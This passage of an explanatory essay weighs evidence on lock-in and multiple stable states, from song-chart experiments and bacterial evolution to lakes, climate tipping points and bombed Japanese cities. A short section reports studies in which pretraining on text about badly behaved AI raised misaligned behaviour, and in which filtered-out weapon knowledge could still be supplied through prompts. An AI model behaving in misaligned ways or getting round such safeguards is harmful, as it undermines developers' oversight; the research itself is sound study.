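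The other evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers extracted concepts from users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, and arranged them in a tree of related ideas. They measured diversity by how widely the messages ranged across the tree. If the loop was narrowing people's thinking, diversity should have fallen over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant.

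The second test checked whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a model version trained on newer human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches with data, though some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

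Qiu and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary, which seems right. A version switch changes the model's abilities and style as well as its training data, so the trend could bend without any feedback from users' beliefs. The range of topics people bring to a chatbot also only roughly reflects what they believe. The bends are somewhat more likely if the loop exists than if it doesn't, but a year of messages can't show whether anyone's beliefs have become hard to change. The equivalent of pouring balls into the urn would be to randomly vary what a chatbot tells different users, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

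### From a possible outcome to a likely one

Equations with several possible outcomes are easy to write. Cheon and Poghosyan, in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, model a state by its size, social cohesion and cultural resources. They change only the starting size, using four values from 0.245 to 0.405, and the state either rises and falls once, falls after a second rise, becomes permanent after large swings, or is stable almost from the beginning. A model that can produce all four outcomes would have matched almost any empire, so the very good match they see with what historians know is weak evidence for it. They also chose the parameters to give interesting behaviour and did not estimate them from records of real states.

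Such a model can refute the claim that some outcome is impossible, or that small early differences must always fade. It can also identify what researchers need to measure. For skill, they need to measure how strongly people's reliance on AI responds to results and how fast unused abilities decay. For shared beliefs, they need the product of the two trust weights and the number of users. Similarly, the case for runaway progress in AI software depends on whether the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Even if a threshold exists, researchers can't tell which side of it the world is on without such measurements.

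The simplest versions also keep their rules fixed as the system evolves, a strong assumption for a technology that changes every few months. Huang and Vishnoi relax this assumption in one variant by letting the AI improve over time. The boundary between the basins then shifts as the person learns, and someone who started on the high-skill side can end up in the low-skill basin because the boundary has moved past them.

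## Experiments that repeat the same start many times

Repeated runs from the same start can distinguish a Pólya urn from a coin with a hidden bias, which a single run can't do. Across a hundred urns, the final shares of red balls are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two urns picked at random differ by a third on average. A hundred copies of the same biased coin all end near the same share of heads. The average difference between runs with the same start therefore measures how much chance events after the start determine the outcome.

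That measure needs a baseline, because some difference appears even when early events have no influence. Two groups of 700 people from the same town will rarely vote in exactly the same way. The measure also needs many runs. An outcome with a 10% chance in each run has about a 43% chance of not appearing in eight runs.

### Eight copies of one music chart

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The site assigned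 people at random and every song began with no downloads, so the eight worlds had the same start and the same kind of audience.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds. If mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j, then

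U = the average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all songs i and all pairs of worlds j and k.

If a song gets 5% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair of worlds is three percentage points. For a baseline, the researchers took the visitors who saw no download counts, split them at random into two groups, each about the size of one world, and measured how far the groups differed. They repeated the split and the measurement a thousand times.

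Inequality was higher in the worlds with download counts, and people in those worlds followed the chart more strongly. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures for both.

| | Random grid | List sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |
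| Gini coefficient without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

The songs' appeal, measured by their popularity among visitors who saw no counts, limited the effect of chance. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing a song's appeal therefore helped surprisingly little in forecasting how well it would do. With the sorted list, a forecaster who knew exactly how popular every song was without social influence would have made errors only 16% smaller than one who predicted equal shares for all 48 songs. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, the errors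 would have been 38% smaller. Those participants each listened to about twice as many songs, which Salganik and Watts suspect kept good songs from going unnoticed.

Not every early accident mattered. In one world of the first experiment, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song. Inequality in that world fell sharply, then slowly rose again and finished at 0.33, well within the range of the other seven worlds.

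### False starts that correct themselves

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let song charts develop and then inverted the displayed counts. The most popular song appeared with the count of the least popular, the second with the count of the 47th, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs began to recover.

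The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed these data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the better song in every swapped pair gained ground. Among later participants, the song that had been top before the swap was already downloaded about as often as its rival in one world (75 downloads to 74) and more often in the other (99 to 58).

The explanation is a simple condition. A lead sustains itself only if the next person chooses the leading option with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose a share q of people would choose option A if left alone, a share x has chosen it so far, and each newcomer gives weight w to the crowd. The newcomer then chooses A with probability

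(1 − w)q + wx.

For any w below 1, this equals x only when x = q. So unless people copy one another completely, the process has one attractor, which is the share they would have reached without copying.

x can take a very long time to get close to q. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to n to the power −(1 − w), where n is the number of choices so far. When w is 0.5, reducing the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as many choices. When w is 0.9, halving it takes about a thousand times as many. Someone who watched a population with w at 0.9 grow from a hundred members to ten thousand would see the early lead shrink by little more than a third, and might well call it permanent. Such a lead would be a clear case of persistence without path dependence.

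Van de Rijt therefore checked whether the song rankings in the original Music Lab experiments were still changing. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the order of the songs in each half with their order among visitors who saw no download counts. The match was closer in the later half in all eight worlds of the first experiment and in seven of the eight in the second. Salganik and Watts had concluded from their own curves that a longer experiment would have changed little. Both findings can be true, because their curves tracked the size of the differences in market share, while van de Rijt tracked the order of the songs. He accepts that nobody could have predicted how big each hit would be, but he expects the better songs to end up ahead.

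To observe a complete correction, he asked 5,068 people to make seven choices between pairs of options, including two wallpapers, two pieces of music and two film stars imagined as presidential candidates. Among people who saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the weaker option, depending on the pair. He showed most of the others a false history in which about 93% of earlier participants had chosen the weaker option. In all seven cases, the false lead disappeared and the better option won a majority.

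In a separate condition, people could see only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the software recorded that choice automatically. The weaker option now kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting mistakes usually come from barriers that keep people from trying the alternative, and only rarely from an urge to conform. For AI, it therefore matters whether people who consult a chatbot still come across the answers it leaves out.

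### Narrow leads that last

Other experiments did produce stable majorities for the weaker option without restricting what people could see. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain the difference with two quantities. The first, d, is the better option's advantage when the two are equally popular. If people facing a tie choose A, the weaker option, 45% of the time and B 55%, then d is 0.10. The second, M, is the sudden jump in the chance that the next person chooses A when A's share of earlier choices goes from just under half to just over half. If M is 0.20, that chance jumps from 35% to 55%.

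Once A is slightly ahead, newcomers choose it 55% of the time, so it stays ahead. If the jump is the only social influence, A's share will settle near either 35% or 55%, depending on early luck. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that a lasting majority for the weaker option is possible whenever M is larger than d. With these numbers, such a majority must occur in at least 13% of runs.

They tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's. When M exceeded d, the weaker option finished ahead in at least one run for 28 of 29 questions. When M did not exceed d, this happened for only 5 of 26. They had too little data to estimate M for the other two questions. Even where the weaker option could finish ahead, it did so in only 103 of 280 runs.

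Most of these cases came from an experiment on political opinions by Michael Macy and colleagues. Americans in eight separate worlds said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues, after learning whether Democrats or Republicans in their own world had supported each one more. For 19 of the statements, the party less inclined to agree ended up more supportive in at least one world. This would surprise anyone who assumes that political coalitions hold their views for deep reasons. But the design helped produce the result, because participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much. A one-point lead therefore had the same effect as a forty-point lead, and participants could not see when dissenters had narrowed it.

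The formula also explained results better than it forecast them. Gelastopoulos and colleagues mostly estimated M from the same runs whose endings they then explained, and they had too few data for a strong test on new runs. Some worlds contained only a hundred people, so a few of the majorities might have vanished later. Still, the condition explains results that had looked contradictory, and it gives researchers a reason to look for places where people respond to who is ahead rather than to how far ahead. Examples include rankings, headlines about election polls and talk of which company is "winning" the AI race.

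### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment has been running since 1988, with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* descended from the same ancestral strain. Each day his team moves a sample of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. From time to time they also freeze some of the cells, which they can later revive. In *Return of the coli* (2025), Jeffrey Barrick reports that the populations returned to Michigan State University after a period in Texas and were restarted at 82,000 generations.

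In most respects the populations evolved in parallel. According to Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, while typical pairs differed in fitness by only a few percent. Fitness here means how well the bacteria compete against the ancestor in the same flask. Fitness alone would suggest that chance events in the twelve separate histories had little net effect.

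The liquid also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose, because laboratories kept using a 1950 recipe after the original reason for so much citrate had gone. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. At around generation 31,000, one population evolved this ability and soon grew several times larger. By 2018, after more than 60,000 generations, none of the other eleven had done the same.

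One success in twelve could be luck, if the necessary mutation was equally improbable in every population at every moment, or it could depend on that population's history, if earlier mutations had made the necessary one more likely. *E. coli* *adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) points out that biologists use the word "contingency" both for events that are merely unlikely and for events that depend on something that happened earlier. Twelve runs also give only a rough estimate of the odds, since a single success is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% per population.

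The frozen samples let researchers separate the two meanings. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) describes reruns from 270 cells that Lenski's group had taken from different points in the successful population's history. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always from cells of generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into several lineages. In the lineage that had originally produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 tested cells gave rise to them again, compared with 4 of 152 in its two main rivals. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier changes had raised the odds, one before the lineages separated and one within the successful lineage, thousands of generations before any visible change.

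They also identified the decisive step, in which a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself. This placed a gene for importing citrate beside a switch that is active in the presence of oxygen. At first the change gave the cells almost no benefit, because the cells took more than 60 hours to begin growing on citrate and were transferred to fresh liquid every 24 hours. Further mutations made the ability useful.

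Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the same step into cells from many stages of the experiment. In the original ancestor it may already have helped slightly, by about 1%. But other mutations offered much larger gains at that stage, so any early citrate user would probably have lost out to faster-growing competitors. Later, the population evolved in directions that made the step harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 evolved strains they tested, and in five of them by more than 20%. Only after further mutations removed the harm, and competition slowed because the easy improvements were used up, did the opportunity return. (Others who have studied the population think that the step was harmful to begin with and became useful through an early adaptation to feeding on acetate, a waste product that the cells themselves release,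 as *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports. On both accounts the order of events mattered.)

In these bacteria, the ability to use citrate was probably within reach at the start, then out of reach for thousands of generations, and then within reach again. Stories about AI, by contrast, usually describe an opportunity that exists now and will later disappear for good. The new ability took 31,000 generations to appear, but it could be lost quickly while it still gave the bacteria too little benefit to be worth keeping. Blount and colleagues found 13 descendants of an early citrate user that had lost the extra copy of DNA and the ability with it.

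### Conventions among language models

Researchers can also repeat histories with AI systems, and copies of a language model are much easier to start identically than people. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of copies play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a short list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and they remembered only their own recent rounds. No agent could see the whole group, but each group still settled on one shared name.

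Over many runs, some names won far more often than others, whereas early luck alone should have made every name on the list win about equally often. This happened even when the models had shown no preference among the names before interacting, so testing a single agent would not have revealed where the group was likely to end up. Several outcomes were possible from the same start, but their basins had very different sizes. The simulated debates of Qiu and colleagues had left open whether the same start could lead to different outcomes.

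Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave a rival name. Once this committed minority passed a critical size, the whole group switched to its name. A convention that looks completely stable when agents make only random mistakes can therefore still give way to a small group that consistently promotes one alternative. The critical size varied widely with the model and the name being displaced, so the result gives no general percentage for AI systems, let alone human societies. The game also rewards agreement itself, whereas Van de Rijt's participants gained nothing by agreeing, which is one reason their false starts faded.

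### Early training and later correction

A more direct test of early influence is to change what a model learns first and see whether later training removes the effect. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, they shape it into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves acceptably. If pretraining has a lasting effect on a model's values, scenarios in which developers' early choices matter become more plausible.

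In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text containing different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Models trained on more discussion of badly behaved AI behaved worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

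This is good evidence that the content of early training can matter, because the researchers chose it themselves and kept the rest of the process similar. It is weaker evidence about whether the difference is permanent. If each further round of corrective training halved the remaining difference, a gap of 36 percentage points would fall below one point after six rounds. If the gap instead levelled off at ten points, more of the same training would not remove it. In both cases the gap would be smaller but still there after one round, so researchers would have to keep training and measure the gap after each round to tell the two apart.

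In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring how hard an early choice is to reverse. They removed text that could help someone develop biological weapons from the pretraining data, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, far more than models protected only by later training. But the filtering was easy to get around, because the models could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Anyone claiming that a feature of AI is "locked in" therefore needs to specify which ways of undoing or bypassing it the claim covers.

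Both studies changed the starting material on purpose, so they test whether a specific early condition selects the outcome. They don't show that a random early difference grows. Testing that would require training many models on the same text with different random starting values and comparing their characters, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest.

### From a laboratory to a civilisation

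Critics object that 48 songs or a flask of bacteria can't stand in for a civilisation. Most defenders of these experiments reply that the experiments test mechanisms, such as copying, and that mechanisms operate at every scale. The sociologist Morris Zelditch made a similar argument in 1969. He asked, "Can you study an army in a laboratory?" and answered that researchers should instead study the smaller processes at work inside an army.

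That reply is only partly right, as an example from Salganik and Watts shows. In real auctions, a low starting price sometimes leads to a higher final price, even though individuals tend to anchor on the first number they hear, which would predict the opposite. An accurate finding about individuals can therefore give the wrong prediction for a group. Likewise, other mechanisms outside the laboratory can cancel or reverse the effect of a mechanism confirmed inside it.

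It is also hard to tell whether the simplifications make early conditions look more or less important than they are. The Music Lab had no advertising, radio or critics, so its creators expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets. But it also had no new songs, and in real markets newcomers regularly displace the leaders. Participants in its eight worlds didn't know the other worlds existed and couldn't propose a different way of displaying the chart. In a society, people who see an early lead becoming entrenched can change the rules. Jedlička makes this objection to theories of gradual disempowerment. Ecologists have answered the objection that experiments are too small by experimenting on whole lakes, but researchers can run fewer copies of larger systems.

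The experiments are strongest as evidence against sweeping claims. The claim that an early lead always reinforces itself fits poorly with the disappearance of all seven false leads of 93%. Nor do the effects of early accidents always seem to fade, since political opinions changed sides between worlds and only one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. For a particular claim about AI, the likelihood ratio from all of this is close to 1, because the song results are compatible with the leading company's advantage either lasting permanently or fading. To move the ratio further from 1, someone would have to measure in the AI industry what these researchers measured in their experiments: how much more often customers, engineers and governments choose the leader because it leads, and whether they can still reach the alternatives.

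Length remains a serious difficulty, because an experiment can end before an important difference appears. If Lenski had stopped his experiment with bacteria at generation 30,000, he would have seen twelve populations that all lived on glucose and no sign that one of them was about to change. For humans, that many generations would take about 750,000 years.

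## Lakes, ecosystems and climate: detecting shifts between stable states

Ecologists have tried hard to show that systems outside the laboratory have more than one stable state, and their favourite example is the shallow lake. In *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, Scheffer (2001) explains why a lake might stay either clear or murky. In clear water, plants hold down the mud, take up nutrients and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that eat algae. In murky water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, waves and fish stir up the mud, and fish eat the unprotected zooplankton. Of two lakes that receive the same nutrients, one could therefore be clear and the other murky, and clearing the murky one could require cutting its nutrients well below the level at which it became murky.

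### What counts as proof

A sudden change doesn't prove that a lake has two stable states. The lake may have changed abruptly because its surroundings did, or it may be partway through a long cycle. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) gives the example of the North Pacific, where apparent shifts between states look like parts of a regular cycle once the records are long enough.

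To show that a system has two stable states, experimenters must keep external conditions the same, start the system in different ways, and find that the outcomes differ and last. If they disturb the system instead, it must fail to return to its original state after the disturbance ends. Schröder and colleagues say an outcome must last at least one full turnover, long enough for new individuals to replace all the original ones. For example, if researchers remove the predators from a community, some prey may grow too large for predators to eat. These large prey survive when the predators come back, which looks like a new stable state, but no others grow up to replace them when they die.

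An experimenter can meet these criteria in several ways. One is to change a condition slowly, then reverse the change, and see whether the system shifts at a different level in each direction. The experimenter can also disturb the system strongly once, start several copies in different states, or start them identically and see whether they diverge by chance, as in the parallel-run experiments. The first method is so slow that by 2005 only one team, using baker's yeast, had completed it conclusively.

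Schröder and colleagues found 35 relevant experiments, but 14 were not valid tests, mostly because they were too short. Thirteen of the other 21 showed alternative stable states, and eight showed none.

| Setting | Alternative stable states | None | Not a valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If the setting made no difference, a gap this large between laboratory and field would arise only about 3% of the time. Weather and other disturbances may keep natural systems from settling into either state. The laboratory experiments also mostly used small, short-lived organisms, and fieldwork has more practical difficulties. We can't infer how common alternative states are in nature from the total of 13 out of 21, because researchers tend to choose systems where they hope to find them. But the results do show that such states exist, and that a plausible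 feedback isn't enough to establish them in a particular case.

### One lake changed on purpose, and 902 others

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried to detect a whole ecosystem changing. Peter Lake was full of small fish and had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat them. The team added 42 more bass over two summers, and the bass bred. The small fish began to gather in tight groups and then became scarce. By August 2010 the food web resembled that of a nearby lake that bass had dominated all along. The team left that lake alone as a reference, so that any effect of the weather would appear in both.

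Sensors in the lakes measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. During parts of 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll fluctuated much more in Peter Lake than in the reference lake, and its estimated rate of recovery from small disturbances fell close to zero. These signs of critical slowing down appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

Because the researchers caused the change themselves and the reference lake showed no similar pattern, the signals were very unlikely to be a coincidence. But they appeared while the change was already under way, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether it could still have been reversed. Their account also ends as the new food web is taking shape, too early to show whether it would last longer than a generation of bass. Conditions were close to ideal, since the researchers changed the lake slowly,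 measured it very frequently and had a reference lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that such intensive monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for two states, clear and murky, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. In any one summer, algae levels vary so much among lakes with similar nutrients that the data could fit either one state or two. Averaging over several years can distinguish these possibilities. If there are two states, the gap between clear and murky lakes becomes easier to see, and a single line relating nutrients to algae fits no better than before. If there is only one state, the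 variation between years cancels out and the lakes move closer to the line. The researchers checked on simulated lakes that their method could tell these cases apart.

The data from real lakes resembled the simulations with a single stable state. In the 99 lakes with long enough records, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages, and the data did not split into two groups. This is strong evidence that shallow lakes do not normally have two stable states, but weaker evidence about any particular lake. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a narrower range of nutrients, in case the two states occur only there, only 27 lakes had five-year averages.

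They also suggest why the older theory looked so convincing. Removing the fish that eat zooplankton can quickly turn a murky lake clear, as if it had jumped to another attractor. But where nutrients stayed high, the water usually became murky again over five to ten years, so researchers who stopped observing after three years would have reported a new stable state.

Doubts about thresholds extend beyond lakes. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because long, good records are rare. It also cites a large synthesis of data from many ecosystems that rarely detected thresholds and, according to Davidson and colleagues, mostly found that effects grew progressively. Such pooled data can hide real thresholds. If ten lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at ten different nutrient levels, their average murkiness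 rises in ten small steps that ordinary noise would blur into a slope. So the synthesis is only weak evidence against a threshold in any one ecosystem, but it's a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict where the threshold lies.

### Warnings chosen with hindsight

Researchers have often tested warning signals on records of famous collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show how this can mislead. They simulated populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold, and kept conditions constant. Eventually 266 populations collapsed by chance alone, with no loss of stability for a warning signal to detect. Yet variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise in these populations before they collapsed than in the simulated populations as a whole.

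This happens because a stable population tends to return to its usual size, so it can reach the threshold only through an unusual run of losses. During such a run, each reading is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the population moves far from its average, which raises the variance. Although the signal does precede the collapse, a population that shows it is still more likely to recover than to collapse. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that large excursions can produce the same misleading pattern even when the population recovers.

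The fallacy takes its name from the courtroom. In a 1968 California case, the prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the description of the culprit. A match doesn't make someone almost certainly guilty, because other people in a population of millions might match too.

A collection of collapses can show how often a signal precedes collapse, but judging how informative the signal is also requires knowing how often it appears in systems that survive. Suppose variance rises before 80% of collapses but also rises in 60% of healthy systems. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so seeing the signal raises a 1% risk of collapse only to about 1.3%. People who study lasting dominance have the same problem if they examine only the empires and companies that stayed dominant, and omit those that had an equally strong early lead but lost it.

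*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two authors, reports that reliable detection can be difficult even when the theory's assumptions hold. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer collapses but goes off more often in healthy systems.

### Tests that include the survivors

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested early warning signals on stable and changing populations, using records of algae and zooplankton from nine lakes. To count as a shift between stable states, a record had to show a sudden jump over time, a large response to a small change in conditions, two clusters of values, and some sign of hysteresis. Only 4 of the 18 records met all four criteria. Those four came from different lakes, and in each of those lakes the other record did not qualify,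 so the classification depended on whether the researchers measured algae or zooplankton.

Most of the warning methods were no better than chance at identifying which records were heading for such a shift. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the approaching shifts in monthly data, but it also raised a false alarm for 80% of the records without one, so the likelihood ratio of its warnings was only 1.15.

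*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test on ten beehives in northern Italy. Five colonies with heavy mite infestations collapsed, and five treated colonies survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing.

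| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The most useful signal was a drop in hive temperature, which can be used without any theory of tipping points. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the rest of the study suggests why the other signals did badly. In a standard model of a colony, recovery does slow before collapse, but in simulations the signals took about 1,600 days of frequent measurements to become statistically significant, much longer than beekeepers can usually wait. Temperature was also a poor proxy for colony strength, because some hives stayed warm while losing bees.

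Proverbio and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a system can slow down before it collapses, whether the available measurements can reveal the slowing, and whether the slowing distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't. A "yes" to one question does not imply a "yes" to the next. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, add that the signals can precede non-catastrophic changes, and that in some systems recovery speeds up before a transition.

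### A date for the Atlantic

Climate scientists have also tried to estimate when a tipping point will arrive. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. It has two stable states in a range of models, and enough fresh water entering the North Atlantic could make it collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, has relied on climate models and considers a full collapse unlikely this century. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, instead used the growing variance and autocorrelation in past observations to estimate that the collapse would occur around the middle of this century.

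Ben-Yami and colleagues reanalysed the problem in 2024 and found a range of possible dates far too wide to use. A simple example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a century of records suggests that some measure of stability has fallen from 100 to 80. If it keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach zero in 400 years. But if the present value is really 70, it will take only about 230 years, and if it is 90, it will take 900. If the value is still 100, there is no decline from which to predict a date.

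Assuming the wrong type of threshold would also shift the predicted date. The studies examined in *Predicting tipping points* (2026) assume that the present stable state will meet the boundary of its basin and vanish, as in the simple equation with two stable states. The paper questions whether the collapses in climate simulations are moves from one stable state to another, since some could be temporary responses.

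In climate simulations, statistical signals of a coming collapse can require centuries of data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in one model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Using a different model, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the usual signals depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. They propose monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, an amount that reaches a minimum before the simulated collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that the circulation is moving towards that minimum.

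A newer simulation suggests a more visible warning. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) found that the Gulf Stream off Cape Hatteras first drifted north as the circulation weakened, then jumped 219 km within two years. The circulation collapsed a few decades later. Satellites have recorded a northward drift there since 1993, which is indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening now, but a drift is much weaker evidence of a coming collapse than a jump would be. Signals like these rest on a known physical mechanism whose steps scientists can check, whereas many processes can raise the variance.

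### Which requirements a claim about AI could meet

Someone who claims that AI is pushing society towards a point of no return could meet several of these requirements. They would first have to name a variable that companies could measure every month, such as the share of important tasks that staff can still do without AI. Companies could also test small disturbances, for example by withdrawing AI tools from randomly chosen teams for a day and recording how long their work takes to return to normal. If recovery slowed from one quarter to the next, that would at least be the kind of observation the theory predicts. The choice of variable would still matter a great deal, because a company's output could hold steady while its staff lost their skills, much as some hives stayed warm while losing bees.

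The world as a whole has no equivalent of the reference lake. Countries differ in how fast they adopt AI, but many use models from the same few companies and compete in the same markets, so a country that adopts AI slowly is not an unaffected comparison. Nobody has observed a series of civilisations becoming locked in by AI either, so nobody can calculate how often a proposed warning sign would be right or raise a false alarm. The theory behind the signals also assumes that the pressure on a system changes slowly compared with the system's own responses, but AI developers release new models every few months, while laws and institutions often take years to adjust.

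Researchers are in a much better position to study smaller claims, such as whether companies or schools can become trapped in dependence on AI. There are thousands of companies and schools, some will adopt AI late, and some will try to reverse course. Researchers could follow them all, including those that recover, and check whether the dependence outlasts the staff who first adopted the tools, which would be the equivalent of a full turnover. But the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would consist largely of machines that need never die, so a full turnover might never happen.

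## Natural experiments on cities and institutions

We have only one world to study, but there are many similar cities, and some have suffered shocks that others escaped. Researchers call such an event a *natural experiment* when it lets them make a comparison that nobody designed. A war may wreck a city but leave its harbour intact, or a new technology may make the harbour useless while the city still stands. If geography alone decides where people live, the wrecked city should recover and the city with the useless harbour should shrink. If an early start matters in its own right, the wrecked city might never recover, and the other might keep growing.

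### Bombed cities that grew back

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein 2002) followed 303 cities through the war and the two decades after it. About 80% of the 303 escaped almost untouched, often for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Sapporo was largely out of range, and Nagasaki was hit with an atomic bomb only because cloud hid the primary target, Kokura.

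The method rests on a simple model. Let s be the logarithm of a city's share of the population. It consists of a size Ω that the city's location supports, plus a deviation ε, and a fraction ρ of each deviation survives into the next period:

s = Ω + ε, and next period's ε = ρε + any new shock.

If bombing cuts s by 0.20 and ρ is 0.25, a loss of only 0.05 remains one period later, so the city has gained 0.15 relative to the others. Dividing that gain by the wartime change of −0.20 gives −0.75, which is ρ − 1. A full recovery would give −1, and a permanent loss would give 0.

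Davis and Weinstein regressed cities' growth in 1947–60 on their growth in 1940–47, using only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. The coefficient was −1.05, with a standard error of about 0.1, where −1 means full recovery by 1960. When they controlled for each city's prewar growth, they found that the bombed cities had recovered about three quarters of their losses by 1960 and all of them by 1965. Rebuilding grants explain little of this recovery, because the government favoured rural areas.

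Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly, even though many Japanese people feared radiation and discriminated against survivors. Returning refugees can't be the whole explanation, because the bombs immediately killed at least a fifth of Hiroshima's population and at least 8.5% of Nagasaki's.

These results are strong evidence against the theory that city sizes drift at random, with every shock having a permanent effect. They are weaker evidence that Japan's cities could only have ended up where they are, because there may be other stable patterns that the bombing was too weak a shock to bring about. The worst of the bombing lasted five months, and afterwards everyone knew where each city had been, so people looking for customers, employers or relatives had an obvious place to go.

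Davis and Weinstein also found that Japanese regions that were crowded in the year 725 tend to be crowded now (the correlation is 0.60), although the population has grown more than 25-fold. They attribute this mainly to geography, since coasts and plains don't move, but an early start that kept attracting newcomers would produce the same correlation. They also wonder whether Japan is a special case, because its mountains leave few good places for a city.

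### Towns that outlived their purpose

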